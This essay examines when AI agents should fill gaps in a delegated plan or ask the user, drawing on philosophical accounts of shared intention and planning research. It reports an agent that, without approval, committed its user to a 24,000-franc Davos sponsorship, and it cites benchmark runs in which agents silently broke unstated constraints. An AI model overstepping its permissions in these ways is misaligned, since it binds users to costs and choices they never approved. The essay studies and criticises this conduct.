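# When AI agents should fill gaps in a user's plan and when they should ask

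## Delegated tasks, partial plans and gaps

A delegated agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a multi-step task on a user's behalf. It consists of a language model and a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a way to reach the user. Given a request, the model proposes an action, such as searching a calendar. The harness performs the action and returns the result, which the model uses to propose the next step. This loop repeats until the task is done or something stops it. People use these agents for work ranging from sorting email to writing software, and the agents now run for longer without stopping. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the longest runs of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months.

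People rarely give a complete plan when they delegate a task. Suppose a manager, Ana, asks her agent to arrange a two-day meeting for her team in Lisbon in March, and is then busy all afternoon. Her request leaves five matters open. She gave no dates, though her calendar shows two free weeks. She named no hotel, and many would be suitable. She mentioned no budget, but her company has a travel policy. Two contractors work alongside the team, and only Ana knows whether she wants to invite them. A hotel may also require a non-refundable deposit. The agent can pay it, but Ana has not said whether it is allowed to.

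Ana has given her agent a partial plan, which sets a goal and some steps and leaves the rest for later. Each of the five open matters is a gap, meaning something the user's plan leaves open that must be settled to complete the task.

### Why plans are partial

A careful planner can leave gaps in a plan. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, the philosopher Michael Bratman (2022) gives the example of his plan to visit his sister in Boston next month. The plan already requires him to buy an airline ticket and rules out a ticket to Paris, but it does not settle how he will get from the airport to his sister's house. He knows he will have to decide that, and he trusts himself to do so in time.

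Bratman names two limits that make it sensible to leave plans partial. People can put only so much mental effort into working out details in advance. They also learn some facts only later, so someone who settles a detail today may be guessing at something they would know next month.

People fill in partial plans in stages. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman gives the example of intending to fly home to San Francisco on a Sunday evening, for which he needs a way to get from his hotel to the airport. He can't take the afternoon limousine because he has arranged to meet an old friend that afternoon. That leaves a cab or the bus, and he weighs speed and convenience against cost. His earlier plans created the need for a decision and ruled out one option before he began weighing the others. They also affect when he must fill in the details, because on Bratman's account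 a plan needs only as much detail at any time as its owner believes it requires by then.

Ana's request guides her agent's work in the same way. Lisbon is settled, so a cheaper venue in Porto would not meet her request. The agent needs dates before it can compare room prices, but it does not need a dinner menu yet.

Bratman can leave the airport transfer open because he will settle it himself, knowing what he likes, what he can spend and whom he has promised to see. Ana's agent, however, has to complete her plan without most of that knowledge and without her authority to decide. Bratman's theory does extend to people who act together and whose plans have to fit one another, but delegation starts from this split between the person who has the plan and the agent that fills it in.

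*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) suggests that Ana could get worse results by writing everything down. The experiment used 60 plausible requirements across three tasks and checked whether language models met the ones that the prompt left out. The models could often guess them, but did so inconsistently, and the guesses were more likely to go wrong after a model update. However, putting every requirement into one prompt made performance worse, because the models had a limited ability to follow long, complex instructions. Later models may well lose less performance this way, but they would not remove Bratman's two limits, which apply to the user.

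### Gaps, underspecification and ambiguity

Not every unstated detail is a gap. Ana has also said nothing about name badges, but the meeting can go ahead without a decision on them. Closing a gap often means taking on a sub-goal, a stated or unstated intermediate aim that serves the user's goal. Ana's two-day meeting needs a room and a check that her colleagues are free, though she mentioned neither.

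A request is underspecified when the request and its context do not determine which action the user wants. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a version of this idea precisely for puzzles with a single right answer. A puzzle is underspecified if the complete states of affairs consistent with its rules and the known facts do not all give the same answer. For example, an animal known only to swim could be a penguin or a dolphin. The degree of underspecification, k, is the size of the smallest set of unknown facts that would determine the answer whatever those facts turned out to be. In the paper's example, the animal could be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle, and k is 3 because the set consists of whether it has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers. Sometimes one question is enough, since an animal that turns out to have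 gills must be the shark.

Everyday tasks fit this definition only partly. Dozens of hotels would suit Ana, so the hotel is underspecified by the puzzle's standard, yet there is no hidden right answer for the agent to discover. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a study of agents that repair software, uses a more practical test. It defines an instruction as underspecified when the missing information would prevent an expert from producing a successful solution. A competent human assistant could choose Ana's hotel without asking her, but could not work out from the request whether she wants the contractors there.

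The same researchers point out that real tasks often contain several gaps that depend on one another and become apparent only as the work proceeds. In Ana's task, the contractors affect the headcount, the headcount determines the number of rooms, and the price of the rooms determines whether the trip fits the company's policy. An agent that guesses wrong about the contractors will therefore also get the headcount, the number of rooms and the policy check wrong, even though its arithmetic is correct.

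Ambiguity is a narrower notion, in which the words of a request allow more than one reasonable reading. "Her team" may or may not include the two contractors. The missing budget is not ambiguous in this sense, because Ana said nothing about money. Researchers define the terms differently. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses "underspecification" only for requests that lack critical information, and it treats semantic ambiguity, where each reading leads to a different answer that could be complete in itself, as a separate category. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats ambiguous and missing information as two forms of underspecification. The broader usage suits delegated work better, because Ana's agent has to decide how many rooms to book whether her words were unclear or absent.

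### Four kinds of missing information

Different kinds of gap cause different problems, so it helps to know what kind of information is missing. Pu and colleagues at the data company Scale AI examined agents' failures on 33 simulated office tasks, identified the missing information that had made agents fail or diverge, and sorted it into four kinds.

| Kind | What the agent does not know | Example from Pu and colleagues |
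|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce, or what counts as finished | "Write the summary." For whom, and how long? |
| Constraint | The limits, thresholds or methods that apply | "Book a reasonable flight." On what budget? |
| Input | Which source, file or system to use | "Use the latest dataset." Which one, and where is it? |
| Context | The background needed to read the request correctly | "Send the report to the team." Which team, and by email or chat? |

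Ana's goal is clear enough, though it would not have been if she had only asked the agent to "sort out Lisbon". The budget she left out is a constraint. If the company keeps several versions of its travel policy, the agent also lacks an input, because it doesn't know which version is current. Whether the contractors belong to the team is a matter of context.

The deposit fits less neatly because the agent may know everything about it, including the amount, the deadline and the terms, and still not know whether it may pay. It lacks authority, which is what the user has permitted it to decide or do, as distinct from what it is technically able to do. *AM-Bench* covers authority under constraints, which Huang and colleagues define as permitted actions, rules on access and approval, and requirements to leave certain things intact. Between them, the two schemes use "constraint" for both a spending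 limit and a permission. An agent can often find a spending limit in a document, but a permission has to come from somebody entitled to give it.

### What an agent can do about a gap

An agent that notices a gap has five options. It can decide for itself, as is natural with the hotel. It can look up the answer, since Ana's calendar narrows the dates and the travel policy gives the budget. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found a similar division in software work. Some of the details agents asked for were about which files to change, which they could have found in the code, while others were about how the program should behave, which the person reporting the bug could tell them.

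The agent can also ask a clarification question, which is a question to the user meant to close a gap before the agent acts on it. The agent should ask one about the contractors. Or it can act on a provisional assumption, which is an answer that it adopts for now, tells the user about and can still change. For example, an agent makes a provisional assumption if it reserves rooms for the contractors, tells Ana and can cancel for free. If the rooms are non-refundable, the assumption is not provisional, even if the agent tells her. Finally, the agent can leave the gap open and continue with the rest of the task, either because nothing depends on the gap yet or because the decision is not the agent's to make.

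Researchers who observe agents from the outside can distinguish fewer categories than this. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that write long research answers, sorts responses to an underspecified query into three classes: the agent asked, it stated an assumption and went ahead, or it showed no sign of recognizing the problem. The third class would include both agents that missed the gap and agents that noticed it, settled it sensibly and saw no need to mention it.

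Users may also struggle to see the difference, which makes silent choices risky. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 86 everyday tasks with a simulated user, a language model that plays the user and answers the agent's questions. Most of the GPT and Claude models tended to state their assumptions, but the smaller variants were exceptions. The Qwen and Google models often filled in missing information without asking or saying so. In the paper's example of the possible consequences, a traveler who relies on public transport could book accommodation based on a travel plan and only then discover that the plan assumed a car.

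Developers expect their models to fill some gaps themselves and ask about others. OpenAI expects agents to fill in details on their own while carefully controlling real-world side effects, according to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's published rules for model behavior. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should behave, tells Claude not to assume too much about what a user "really" wants, and to ask when the ambiguity is genuine. Both documents leave a good deal to judgment, and a designer might prefer a simpler rule.

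### Why "always ask" and "never ask" both fail

Suppose Ana's agent asks about every gap. It sends her five questions at two o'clock, and she reads them at six. The agent could have found two of the answers in documents available to it, and she has no opinion about the hotel. The afternoon is over, and she now has to do most of the planning herself.

Claude Code can ask the user a multiple-choice question in the middle of a job. Tsukuboshi (2026) explains in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* that a user who steps away while the question is on the screen comes back to find the work stopped. Thariq, the Anthropic engineer who built the question feature, wrote in July 2026 that he had received a lot of feedback about questions unexpectedly blocking long jobs. One user replied that he had walked away from what he hoped would be hours of work and returned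 to a question the agent had asked near the start. Pu and colleagues identify three drawbacks of asking questions: they interrupt the person, add a wait, and reduce trust when they become excessive.

Thariq's change let the agent carry on when nobody answered its questions. Some of the same users objected just as strongly to this, complaining that the agent was acting without them, because they had come to treat the questions as a safeguard. Anthropic then made the setting optional.

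*AM-Bench* measures the damage done by the opposite rule. Huang and colleagues wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks, one complete and six with the goal, context or constraints ambiguous or missing. They ran every pairing of five models and four harnesses, 20,160 runs in all, and checked separately whether the agent finished the work and whether it followed the original task's rules. Agents finished 77.0 percent of runs with complete instructions and 13.8 percent with the goal missing. With the constraints missing, they finished 77.5 percent, but none of those finished runs followed the rules.

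Nobody answered the agents' questions in this test, so some of the unfinished runs belong to agents that had stopped to wait for a reply, which may have been the right thing to do. The zero is also harsh, because the evaluators held the agents to rules that the request no longer stated. Even with these caveats, the two kinds of gap have different effects. Work tends to stall when the goal is missing, so the user can see that something is wrong, whereas work with a missing constraint reaches its end and looks complete.

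An agent that never asks would give Ana the second kind of result. By six o'clock she would have dates that suit her, a decent hotel and a total within the company's policy. But the agent might have invited two contractors she did not mean to invite, or left out two who then heard about the meeting from colleagues. She could fix either problem with an awkward message. If the agent had also paid the deposit and the dates then had to move, the deposit would be lost.

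## What shared intention requires of a helper

Ana's agent needs a rule between asking about everything and asking about nothing. People who work together have a similar problem, since they often start before settling the details and then have to fit their plans together. Philosophers explain how they do this by appeal to shared intention, the linked intentions that guide two or more parties in acting together. Bratman's account supports the rule that helpers should fill a gap when they know their answer fits the other person's plans, and ask when they cannot tell. The rule needs some changes before it suits delegation to an AI agent.

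### Bratman's account of acting together

Two friends walk down Fifth Avenue while a stranger walks beside them at the same speed. All three take care not to bump into each other, but only the friends are walking together. In *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, Bratman (2008) adapts this example from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert to show that acting together takes more than adjusting to what other people do. The stranger could even be looking for ways to slow the friends down. The friends are acting together because they share an intention to walk together.

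In *Shared Cooperative Activity* (1992), Bratman named three features of such activity. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, lists them as mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity and commitment to mutual support. Participants who are mutually responsive adjust to what the others do and intend, and those committed to mutual support are ready to help one another do their parts. A participant need only be willing to help in some of the situations where help would matter.

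The 2022 lecture builds shared intention out of five parts. Bratman's example is a pair of people who intend to travel to Boston together:

- Each intends that the two of them travel to Boston, which is more than intending to make the journey oneself.
- Their intentions interlock, meaning that each intends the trip to come about partly through the other's intention. Throwing the other person into the trunk of a car would not count.
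- Each intends that they get there by way of subplans that mesh, and that they respond to each other along the way. A subplan is one participant's plan for his or her part.
- Each person's intention lasts, other things being equal, only as long as the other's does. The trip may be no fun alone, or each may need the other's help to board the plane.
- All of this is out in the open, so that each can know it about the other.

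Bratman allows that travelers may think only that they are doing this together. The rest of their shared intention may show in how they behave, for instance in their annoyance with themselves when they fail to support the other's part.

Gap-filling depends heavily on each person intending the whole activity. In *Massively Shared Agency* (2011), the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro imagines a couple who each intend only to do their own part in cooking dinner. He makes a side dish, she bakes a cake, and neither is under any pressure to cook the main course. If each instead intends that they cook dinner, the missing main course is a problem for both. The meeting room that Ana never mentioned is the same kind of gap, and an agent that aimed only at the steps she listed would have no reason to book one.

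### What mesh excludes and what it allows

Subplans mesh only when it is possible to carry out all of them successfully, according to the 2014 definition quoted in *Bratman on Shared Intentional Action*, a set of university lecture notes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* gives the example of two people who each intend that they paint a house together. One plans to paint it green all over and the other purple all over, so their subplans do not mesh.

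The painters can still share an intention if they start out with different colors in mind. Each has to intend that their subplans will mesh in the end, so that when they discover the clash they try to resolve it, perhaps by bargaining or by one of them giving way. Two painters who both happened to choose green would not be cooperating in the right way if neither would have cared about a clash.

Mesh also rules out getting one's way by stealth. Shapiro gives the example of two cooks, one who thinks they should deglaze the pan with water and one who thinks they should use wine. While the first cook is looking away, the second replaces the water in the measuring cup with wine, which the first then unknowingly adds to the pan. Both cooks intended that they make dinner and both contributed, but the first carried out a plan that was not hers, even if the dinner may well be better for it. An agent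 would be doing the same thing if it quietly replaced a venue Ana had chosen with one it judged better.

Much remains open to the painters. One can scrape while the other paints. They can have different reasons for painting, such as when one is bothered by the chipped paint and the other is tired of the color. If one of them has no plans about the color, both green and purple fit her plans. Mesh therefore leaves a helper free to decide whatever the other person's plans don't cover. This freedom makes mesh useful for delegation, but it will also cause problems.

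### The argument for filling gaps

An argument about when a helper should ask a question can start from Bratman's view of individual planning, though he did not develop it for that purpose. On this view, a person with a partial plan is under rational pressure to complete it. Someone who intends to visit his sister in Boston but never works out how to get there is incoherent, because he is committed to an end without the means. He is also under pressure to keep the completed plan consistent with his other plans, and not to reopen it without new information.

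The next premise is that this pressure also applies to people who share an intention. If two people intend that they travel to Boston, each intends, in part, that the other gets there. So if one knows that the other needs help with the luggage, Bratman argues, the demand for coherence that leads him to buy his own ticket also gives him reason to carry a bag. The pressure has limits, and in the 2008 paper Bratman expects a participant to be disposed to help when the other needs it and helping is not too much of a burden.

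Some readers, including Hoffman, doubt that one person can intend what another will do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Velleman made this doubt precise. To intend something is to settle that it will happen, and I cannot settle whether the other traveler makes the trip. Bratman replies that a person can intend to spend the afternoon tanning at the beach if he can reasonably predict sun, and can likewise intend a joint trip if he can reasonably predict that the other person will intend it too. I can treat your trip as part of my plan only while I have good reason to expect that you still want to go. A helper who no longer has good reason to expect this should check before doing anything more.

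The last premise limits which completions are acceptable. You and I each intend to act through subplans that mesh, so if I fill a gap in a way that defeats your subplan, I also defeat my own intention. Bratman describes the resulting pressure on me to fill in my subplans so that they fit with and support yours, as you fill in yours. Grosz and Kraus (1996) worked on a similar problem in developing SharedPlans, a formal model of collaboration for teams of people and computers.

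Suppose a helper shares an intention with someone and finds a gap in the plan. If the helper knows that a particular answer meshes with the other person's subplans, it has reason to adopt that answer. If it cannot tell, going ahead risks a clash and doing nothing leaves the plan incomplete, so it has reason to find out. It can sometimes look up the answer, but if only the other person knows, it should ask. This last step goes beyond Bratman's premises because it assumes that the other person is reachable and that the question is less of a burden than the clash would be.

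Shared intention also requires that everything be out in the open, so the agent must report the choices it makes. If Ana's agent books a hotel in the east of Lisbon and does not tell her, she may reserve a restaurant in the west for the evening. Her subplan would be reasonable given what she knew, and the agent would be responsible for the clash.

### Who should fill which gap

So far, both parties have a reason to close the gap, but which of them should do it remains open. Habgood-Coote (2025), in *Collective action, work, and partial plans*, treats a partial plan as a set of open questions. Someone who decides to go to a concert tonight still has to settle which concert to hear and how to get tickets, for example. Habgood-Coote holds that planners should leave a practical question open only if they know how to do what it will require of them. An experienced cook can begin with a rough plan,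 while a novice needs to study the recipe and lay out the ingredients first.

A group can settle its open questions together, one at a time, or divide them among its members. Moving a piano up a staircase suits the first method, because everyone must agree on how to turn each corner. Building a piano suits the second, because one person can make the keyboard while another makes the cabinet. Delegation is mostly like building the piano. Ana can sensibly leave the choice of hotel to her agent if it chooses hotels well. Otherwise, she would do better to give it a list of requirements.

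It also matters who already has the information. Whether to salt potatoes as they roast depends on whether somebody salted the boiling water, so Habgood-Coote suggests giving both jobs to the same cook. Ana already knows how she works with the contractors, and explaining enough of that for the agent to decide would take her longer than deciding herself.

Bratman uses the term "prepackaged cooperation" for cases where people agree on a detailed plan and then carry it out separately, like two explorers who set off on different routes. He regards it as a weaker form of acting together because the participants do not respond to each other along the way. Habgood-Coote disagrees and sees a continuous range, from plans that leave nearly all coordination for later to plans that settle it in advance. A user and an agent need to settle more before the work starts when they are less able to respond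 to each other during it. An agent working through an afternoon when its user cannot reply is close to the prepackaged end, but its instructions are usually far less detailed than that kind of cooperation requires.

### What changes when one party is in charge

Bratman restricts his account to what he calls modest sociality, small-scale activity in which no participant has authority over another. He includes two people singing a duet but leaves out an orchestra with a conductor and a school trip led by a teacher. Ana's relation to her agent belongs with the excluded cases because she sets the task and can change it or call it off without the agent's agreement.

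Shapiro argues that the account can cover such cases with small changes. He imagines friends sailing from New York to Nova Scotia. On their previous voyage they failed to coordinate during storms and lost time deciding whether to stop in Maine, so this time they appoint one of themselves captain. They are still sailing together, and the captain needs everyone's subplans to mesh as much as the crew does, because her plan to dock in Maine will fail if they plan to dock in Nova Scotia. When plans conflict, she can change her own or persuade the crew to change theirs, but unlike them she can also give an order, which they must adopt as their subplan, revising anything that conflicts with it.

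The agent's subplans must therefore still be compatible with the user's, but only the agent has to adjust when they conflict. Painters who disagree about a color can bargain over it, whereas Ana's agent can point out that Porto would be cheaper but must change its own subplans if she still wants Lisbon. Authority also makes asking more useful. Shapiro describes authorities as "mesh-creating" mechanisms because one person's decision can end a disagreement that equals would have to negotiate. A one-line answer from Ana about the contractors would settle the headcount and everything that depends on it.

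Shapiro also thinks it usually makes sense for people to do their own planning, because they tend to be the best judges of what they should do. Letting someone else plan makes sense when the other party knows more, or when deferring saves effort without much risk of error. He has in mind people who submit to an authority, but the reasoning applies just as well to a person in charge who delegates decisions. Choosing a hotel is a good decision to delegate, since the agent can compare two hundred in the time Ana would spend on three.

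On Shapiro's definition, one person has authority over another in a joint activity when she intends him to adopt her directives as subplans, he intends to do so, and both of them know this. In the sailing example, this explains why the crew should follow the captain's orders, but not what a crew member may do when no order covers the case. Selling the spare sail to pay for provisions might mesh with everything the captain has decided, and he might still not be entitled to do it. A helper under authority therefore needs permission as well as a plan that meshes with the decisions already made. The law of agency has long dealt with the same question of permission for human representatives.

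Shapiro's second criticism of Bratman bears on the premise about helping. In his example, Abel offers Baker and Charlie $1,000 each to do as he tells them, then tells Baker to scrape the old paint off Abel's house and Charlie to put on the new. Halfway through, Charlie says he is quitting. Baker replies that he doesn't care, because he will be paid anyway. If Charlie then changes his mind and finishes, the two have intentionally painted the house together, although Baker never intended that they paint it. Shapiro concludes that Bratman's conditions are too strict for large organizations, which always contain people who do their jobs without caring about the result.

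Baker could pick up the brush, tell Abel, or try to talk Charlie into staying, but he does none of these and has no reason to. The reason to fill gaps comes from commitment to the outcome, and a person can take part without that commitment. If Abel had promised to pay only for a finished house, both men would have had reason to make sure it got finished. An agent that does only what its instructions say behaves like Baker. The argument for filling gaps applies to agents that developers build to pursue the user's goal, as OpenAI does when it expects agents to fill in details themselves.

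### Plans the user has not formed yet

Mesh is a relation between existing plans, but many gaps exist because the user has no plan. A painter who has not thought about the color has no subplan that purple could clash with, even if she would hate a purple house. Ana may be in this position with the contractors. If she has not considered whether to invite them, inviting them and leaving them out are both compatible with everything she has planned. An agent that applied the simple rule literally would conclude that either choice meshes and would wrongly pick one, even though a question is most useful in this kind of case.

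Bratman's wording offers a partial remedy. Each participant is under pressure to fit in with the other's subplans as the other fills them in over time, so a cooperative painter would think about the colors his partner may come to want before he buys forty liters of purple. A completion must then fit both the plans the user has and those she would probably form if she considered the matter. This rule is better but harder to apply, because an agent can often find a record of what Ana has planned but has to predict what she would plan, and she may not know herself until somebody asks.

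Bratman counts it as a strength of his account that people can share an intention while acting for different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of legislators from rival parties who pass a law together although each finds the other's motives unacceptable. Those legislators can protect their own purposes when they vote, but a user who delegates a task relies on the helper to protect hers, so the helper must also consider her reasons. Suppose Ana called the meeting because her colleagues have worked together for a year without meeting in person. An agenda that filled both days with presentations would mesh with every plan she has made but defeat the purpose of the trip.

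So the agent must still reject any completion that conflicts with the user's plans, but it can no longer assume that a completion is acceptable just because there is no conflict.

### Whether the user has a claim to be consulted

The discussion so far concerns what is rational for a helper to do. Gilbert thinks that acting together also creates obligations. In her best-known example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, Jack and Sue are walking together and Jack goes too fast for Sue to keep up. Sue is entitled to rebuke him, and Gilbert infers that he had an obligation to notice and do something about it. She traces the obligation to a joint commitment, which people enter when each openly expresses readiness to do so. No one can then cancel or significantly change it unless the others agree.

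If delegation creates a joint commitment, Ana has a claim to be consulted, and an agent that changed her plan without asking would wrong her even if she liked the result. However, Gilbert's requirement applies only to changes in what the parties have committed to. Moving the meeting to Porto would be such a change, while choosing one of dozens of Lisbon hotels would not, since Ana left the hotel open. Gilbert's account therefore strongly supports asking before the agent departs from something the user has settled, but it gives little support for asking about each thing the user has left unsettled.

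Bratman accepts that obligations are common when people act together, but denies that they are essential to acting together. His counterexamples include people who meet by chance and walk together for a moment, people forced to take part, and partners in an atrocity, who can hardly owe it to one another to continue. He also imagines two admirers of Ayn Rand, the novelist who championed self-interest, who sing a duet after each has announced that there are no obligations. He thinks that when obligations do exist, they usually come from familiar moral sources such as promises, assurances and reliance. Gilbert has replied that the obligations she means are not moral and hold even for people who were coerced.

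A designer does not need to settle this dispute, because delegation normally involves assurance and reliance, which create obligations on Bratman's view. When the agent tells Ana that it will arrange the meeting, she relies on that assurance and stops thinking about the task. It is less clear who owes her anything as a result, because software may be unable to have obligations. In that case, her complaint would be against the company that offered the service.

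The philosopher Abraham Roth takes a position between the two. He holds that participants have what he calls contralateral commitments to one another, but he allows that one of them might revise the shared intention alone when circumstances change. The others would then go along with the revision unless they thought it a mistake. This fits a user who is out of reach. If the hotel cancels the booking at three o'clock and Ana is busy until six, the agent can hold rooms elsewhere and tell her, and she can overrule it when she reads the message. Roth's participants all have this power, however, and Ana's agent is not her equal, so it should have less latitude than they do. Limiting the agent to changes Ana can reverse would be reasonable.

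### Whether an AI agent can share an intention

All of these accounts assume that the helper has intentions. John Searle's requires the most. He holds that people who act together have a special kind of intention, the we-intention, which can't be reduced to ordinary intentions and beliefs. He also thinks that a person can have a we-intention while being wrong about everybody else. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, I come to help you with your stalled car and intend that we push it, but you are only stretching your calves against it before a run. Searle says little about how different people's intentions should fit together, so his account gives a helper no guidance about gaps. It does imply that Ana could have a we-intention while wrongly believing that her agent shares it.

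*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), a paper on who should be liable when agents cause harm, examines that mistake. Yao uses Bratman's theory as a diagnostic tool and argues that current AI systems do not meet its conditions, because they do not form we-intentions, have no normative commitments, and cannot take part in genuine common knowledge. But they adjust to feedback, break goals into steps and keep track of context, which creates what Yao calls a "functional illusion" of shared activity. Users who mistake this illusion for real shared activity trust the agent more and supervise it less.

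Yao's leading example comes from a New York Times report of March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, and the organizers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

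In this kind of delegation, Yao says, the user controls the "what" and the agent controls the "how". Heyneman had authorized the attempt to get him into Davos. The agent chose the sponsorship as a means and never proposed it to him, so it was not part of any plan they shared. Yao distinguishes this from autonomous drift, in which an agent adopts an aim that nothing in the user's request leads to. To tell the two apart afterward, Yao proposes checking the interaction log for four things: whether a person set a goal, whether a chain of steps connects that goal to the harmful act, whether the act fell within the permissions granted, and whether the agent crossed a high-risk boundary without confirmation.

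Yao proposes that developers build the norms of shared planning into the product. The agent would have to describe what it is about to do and get the user's approval before any act that is irreversible, affects third parties, involves significant money or has legal consequences. It would also check periodically that it was still pursuing the user's goal, show how certain it was of its advice, and keep records. A user who knowingly switched the agent to an autonomous mode might bear more of the blame, but Yao would not treat that switch as approval for every legally significant act. This is a legal argument based on complaints and incident reports, and it does not show how often these approval requirements would have prevented harm. One advantage of the proposal is that a court could check whether a product has these features without deciding what goes on inside a model.

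Bratman claims only that his conditions are sufficient for acting together, and he allows that other mechanisms might serve the same function. The five parts of his account can therefore describe what an agent has to do, whatever mental states it has or lacks.

The rational pressure does not carry over so easily to an AI agent. People who ignore a gap in a plan they share are failing by their own standards, which tends to move them to act. An agent without intentions has no such standards, so whatever leads it to notice a gap, respect the user's subplans or report its choices has to come from its training and its harness. The same is true of stopping. If Ana drops the idea of a meeting, a colleague helping her would lose interest in booking rooms, but an agent will keep booking them unless somebody has built in a way for it to learn that she changed her mind.

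### Ana's five open matters

The revised rule has two conditions. The agent should fill a gap if it has good grounds to believe that its answer fits what Ana has decided and would probably decide on reflection, and if she has left the decision to it. It should tell her what it chose. If either condition is in doubt, it should check any documents that could resolve the question, and ask Ana if they can't.

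The choice of hotel meets both conditions. A decent, well-placed hotel would not conflict with any plan she has or is likely to form, and she left the choice to the agent when she asked it to arrange the meeting. If her calendar listed a dinner in a particular district, the agent would have to take that into account.

The agent could almost choose the dates without asking, since either of the two free weeks meshes with the plans in Ana's calendar. But she may be thinking of taking one of those weeks off and not have written it down, and the dates also need to suit her colleagues. The agent can pick a week when everybody appears to be free and hold it provisionally, so that any plan Ana has not recorded can come to light before people buy flights.

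Ana's budget depends more on her company than on her, and she could not waive its travel policy by changing her plan. The agent should read the policy and keep within it. It needs to ask Ana only if no suitable arrangement fits the limit, because then something she has already settled has to change.

The agent can't use mesh to decide whether to include the contractors, because Ana may have no subplan about them and either choice is compatible with the rest of her request. She would very probably care which one the agent chose, and she already has the relevant knowledge. The agent should ask her before it books the rooms, because the headcount depends on her answer.

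The deposit is the reverse case. Paying it would fit her plans, but the agent does not know if it has her permission and could not get the money back. Like Heyneman's agent, it has a good way to achieve the user's goal but no sign that the user has agreed to it, though the sum is far smaller than the Davos sponsorship. It should tell her the amount and the deadline, and wait for her answer before paying.

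## How earlier planning systems completed plans with people

Bratman's conditions describe the plans a helper may adopt. A programmer also has to decide what the helper should record about a plan, what it should check before acting and which events should make it send a message. Computer scientists began to work on these questions in the 1980s, when they wanted programs that could hold a conversation about a shared task. They produced two formal theories of acting together, and other researchers built systems in which a person and a program planned together.

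### Recipes and shared plans

The main building block of SharedPlans is the recipe. A recipe for an action is a set of smaller actions and constraints, and performing those actions under those constraints counts as performing the whole action. Some of the smaller actions need their own recipes, so a complete recipe forms a tree that ends in actions an agent can carry out directly.

*Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) uses the example of a dinner for which Kate will make an appetizer, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make dessert together. Kate doesn't need to know Dan's lasagna recipe, but both must know that the dinner has these three parts and that Dan has a recipe he can follow. Constraints on the whole plan also limit its parts. If dinner has to be ready by seven, Dan has less time for his tomato sauce.

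A group has a full SharedPlan when it has a complete recipe and its members have committed themselves to every action in it. Most groups reach that point only after they have already done some of the work. Before then they have a partial SharedPlan, which can be incomplete in four ways:

- The group knows only part of the recipe.
- Someone has taken on a part without having fully planned how to do it.
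- The group has decided to hire an outsider for a part but has not fully planned how.
- Nobody has taken on the part yet.

A single planner can even have a partial plan without a recipe, as long as they have a complete plan for finding one. Kate may know only that she will call her mother or look in a cookbook. Someone who buys a bicycle in a box can plan to assemble it knowing only that the instructions are inside. Ana's agent is in a similar position if it has never booked a venue in Lisbon but knows how to search for one.

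### Intending to act and intending that someone else succeed

Grosz and Kraus distinguish between intending *to* do something and intending *that* something be the case. Only Dan can intend to make the lasagna, and this intention commits him to working out how. Kate intends that Dan be able to make it. She does not have to think about how he will layer the pasta, but she must not knowingly adopt a plan that would stop him. She also has a reason to consider helping.

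Kate and Dan have only one lasagna pan. If Kate intended only that they make dinner, she could use the pan for spinach squares and leave Dan to make spaghetti instead of lasagna. The definition therefore requires her to intend that Dan be able to do the specific task he has taken on. Similarly, suppose Ana has told her agent that she will run a workshop on the first morning. An agent committed only to the meeting taking place could book a room with fixed rows of seats and leave her to change her session.

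The theory also includes a rule that a participant considers helping a partner if doing so would reduce the participant's own burden in getting the joint task done. Dan is already chopping onions for his sauce, so he might consider chopping an extra one for Kate. The rule doesn't commit him to doing it, because it doesn't take his other commitments into account.

Dan can also contract out part of his work, for example by getting Tony to make the noodles in exchange for an evening of child care. Dan then must not do anything that would prevent Tony from making them. Tony has no matching commitment to the dinner, so he is in the same position as the house painter Baker.

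These commitments do not prevent conflicts that nobody knows about. If Dan's lasagna needs mushrooms and he hasn't told Kate, she may use them all in her mushroom puffs. To rule this out, Kate would have to work out every way Dan might cook, or they would both have to report every detail to each other continuously. Grosz and Kraus consider both impractical. They leave designers to choose how much the parties share, and expect designers to require more sharing when an unnoticed conflict would have serious consequences.

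### The obligation to keep planning

By the formal definition, a group has a SharedPlan for an action when it has either a full plan for the action or a partial plan together with a full plan for completing it. The plan for completing the partial plan obliges the parties to keep planning.

The plan for completing a partial plan must itself be full. Grosz and Kraus explain why in the case of one planner. If that plan could also be partial, the planner would need another plan to complete it, and so on, and might never commit to anything. A planner can meet this requirement by committing to a general procedure for filling in details. A group's procedure also has to cover how its members divide tasks and reach agreement. Plans can also become less complete, as when Dan finds that he can't make the lasagna and the group has to return to planning the main course.

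The parties also need to know who may make which decisions. In *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity*, Grosz and Hunsberger propose that participants should change the content of their shared intention only in accordance with a group decision. Without this rule, one person might decide on dinner at Martha's house while the other decides on Larry's. The rule applies to the choice of recipe, the division of tasks and details such as the time and place. Once the group gives one member a task, however, that member alone decides how to do it. The group can also delegate a decision to one member.

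According to Grosz and Hunsberger, a program that takes part in group decisions needs a procedure that specifies what each party can contribute and when, which combinations of contributions count as a decision, and how everyone learns the result. In their example, a musician's software agent learns of a possible Friday concert, checks that the musician is free and emails a proposal to the rest of the band. The proposal becomes a decision when everyone has agreed to it.

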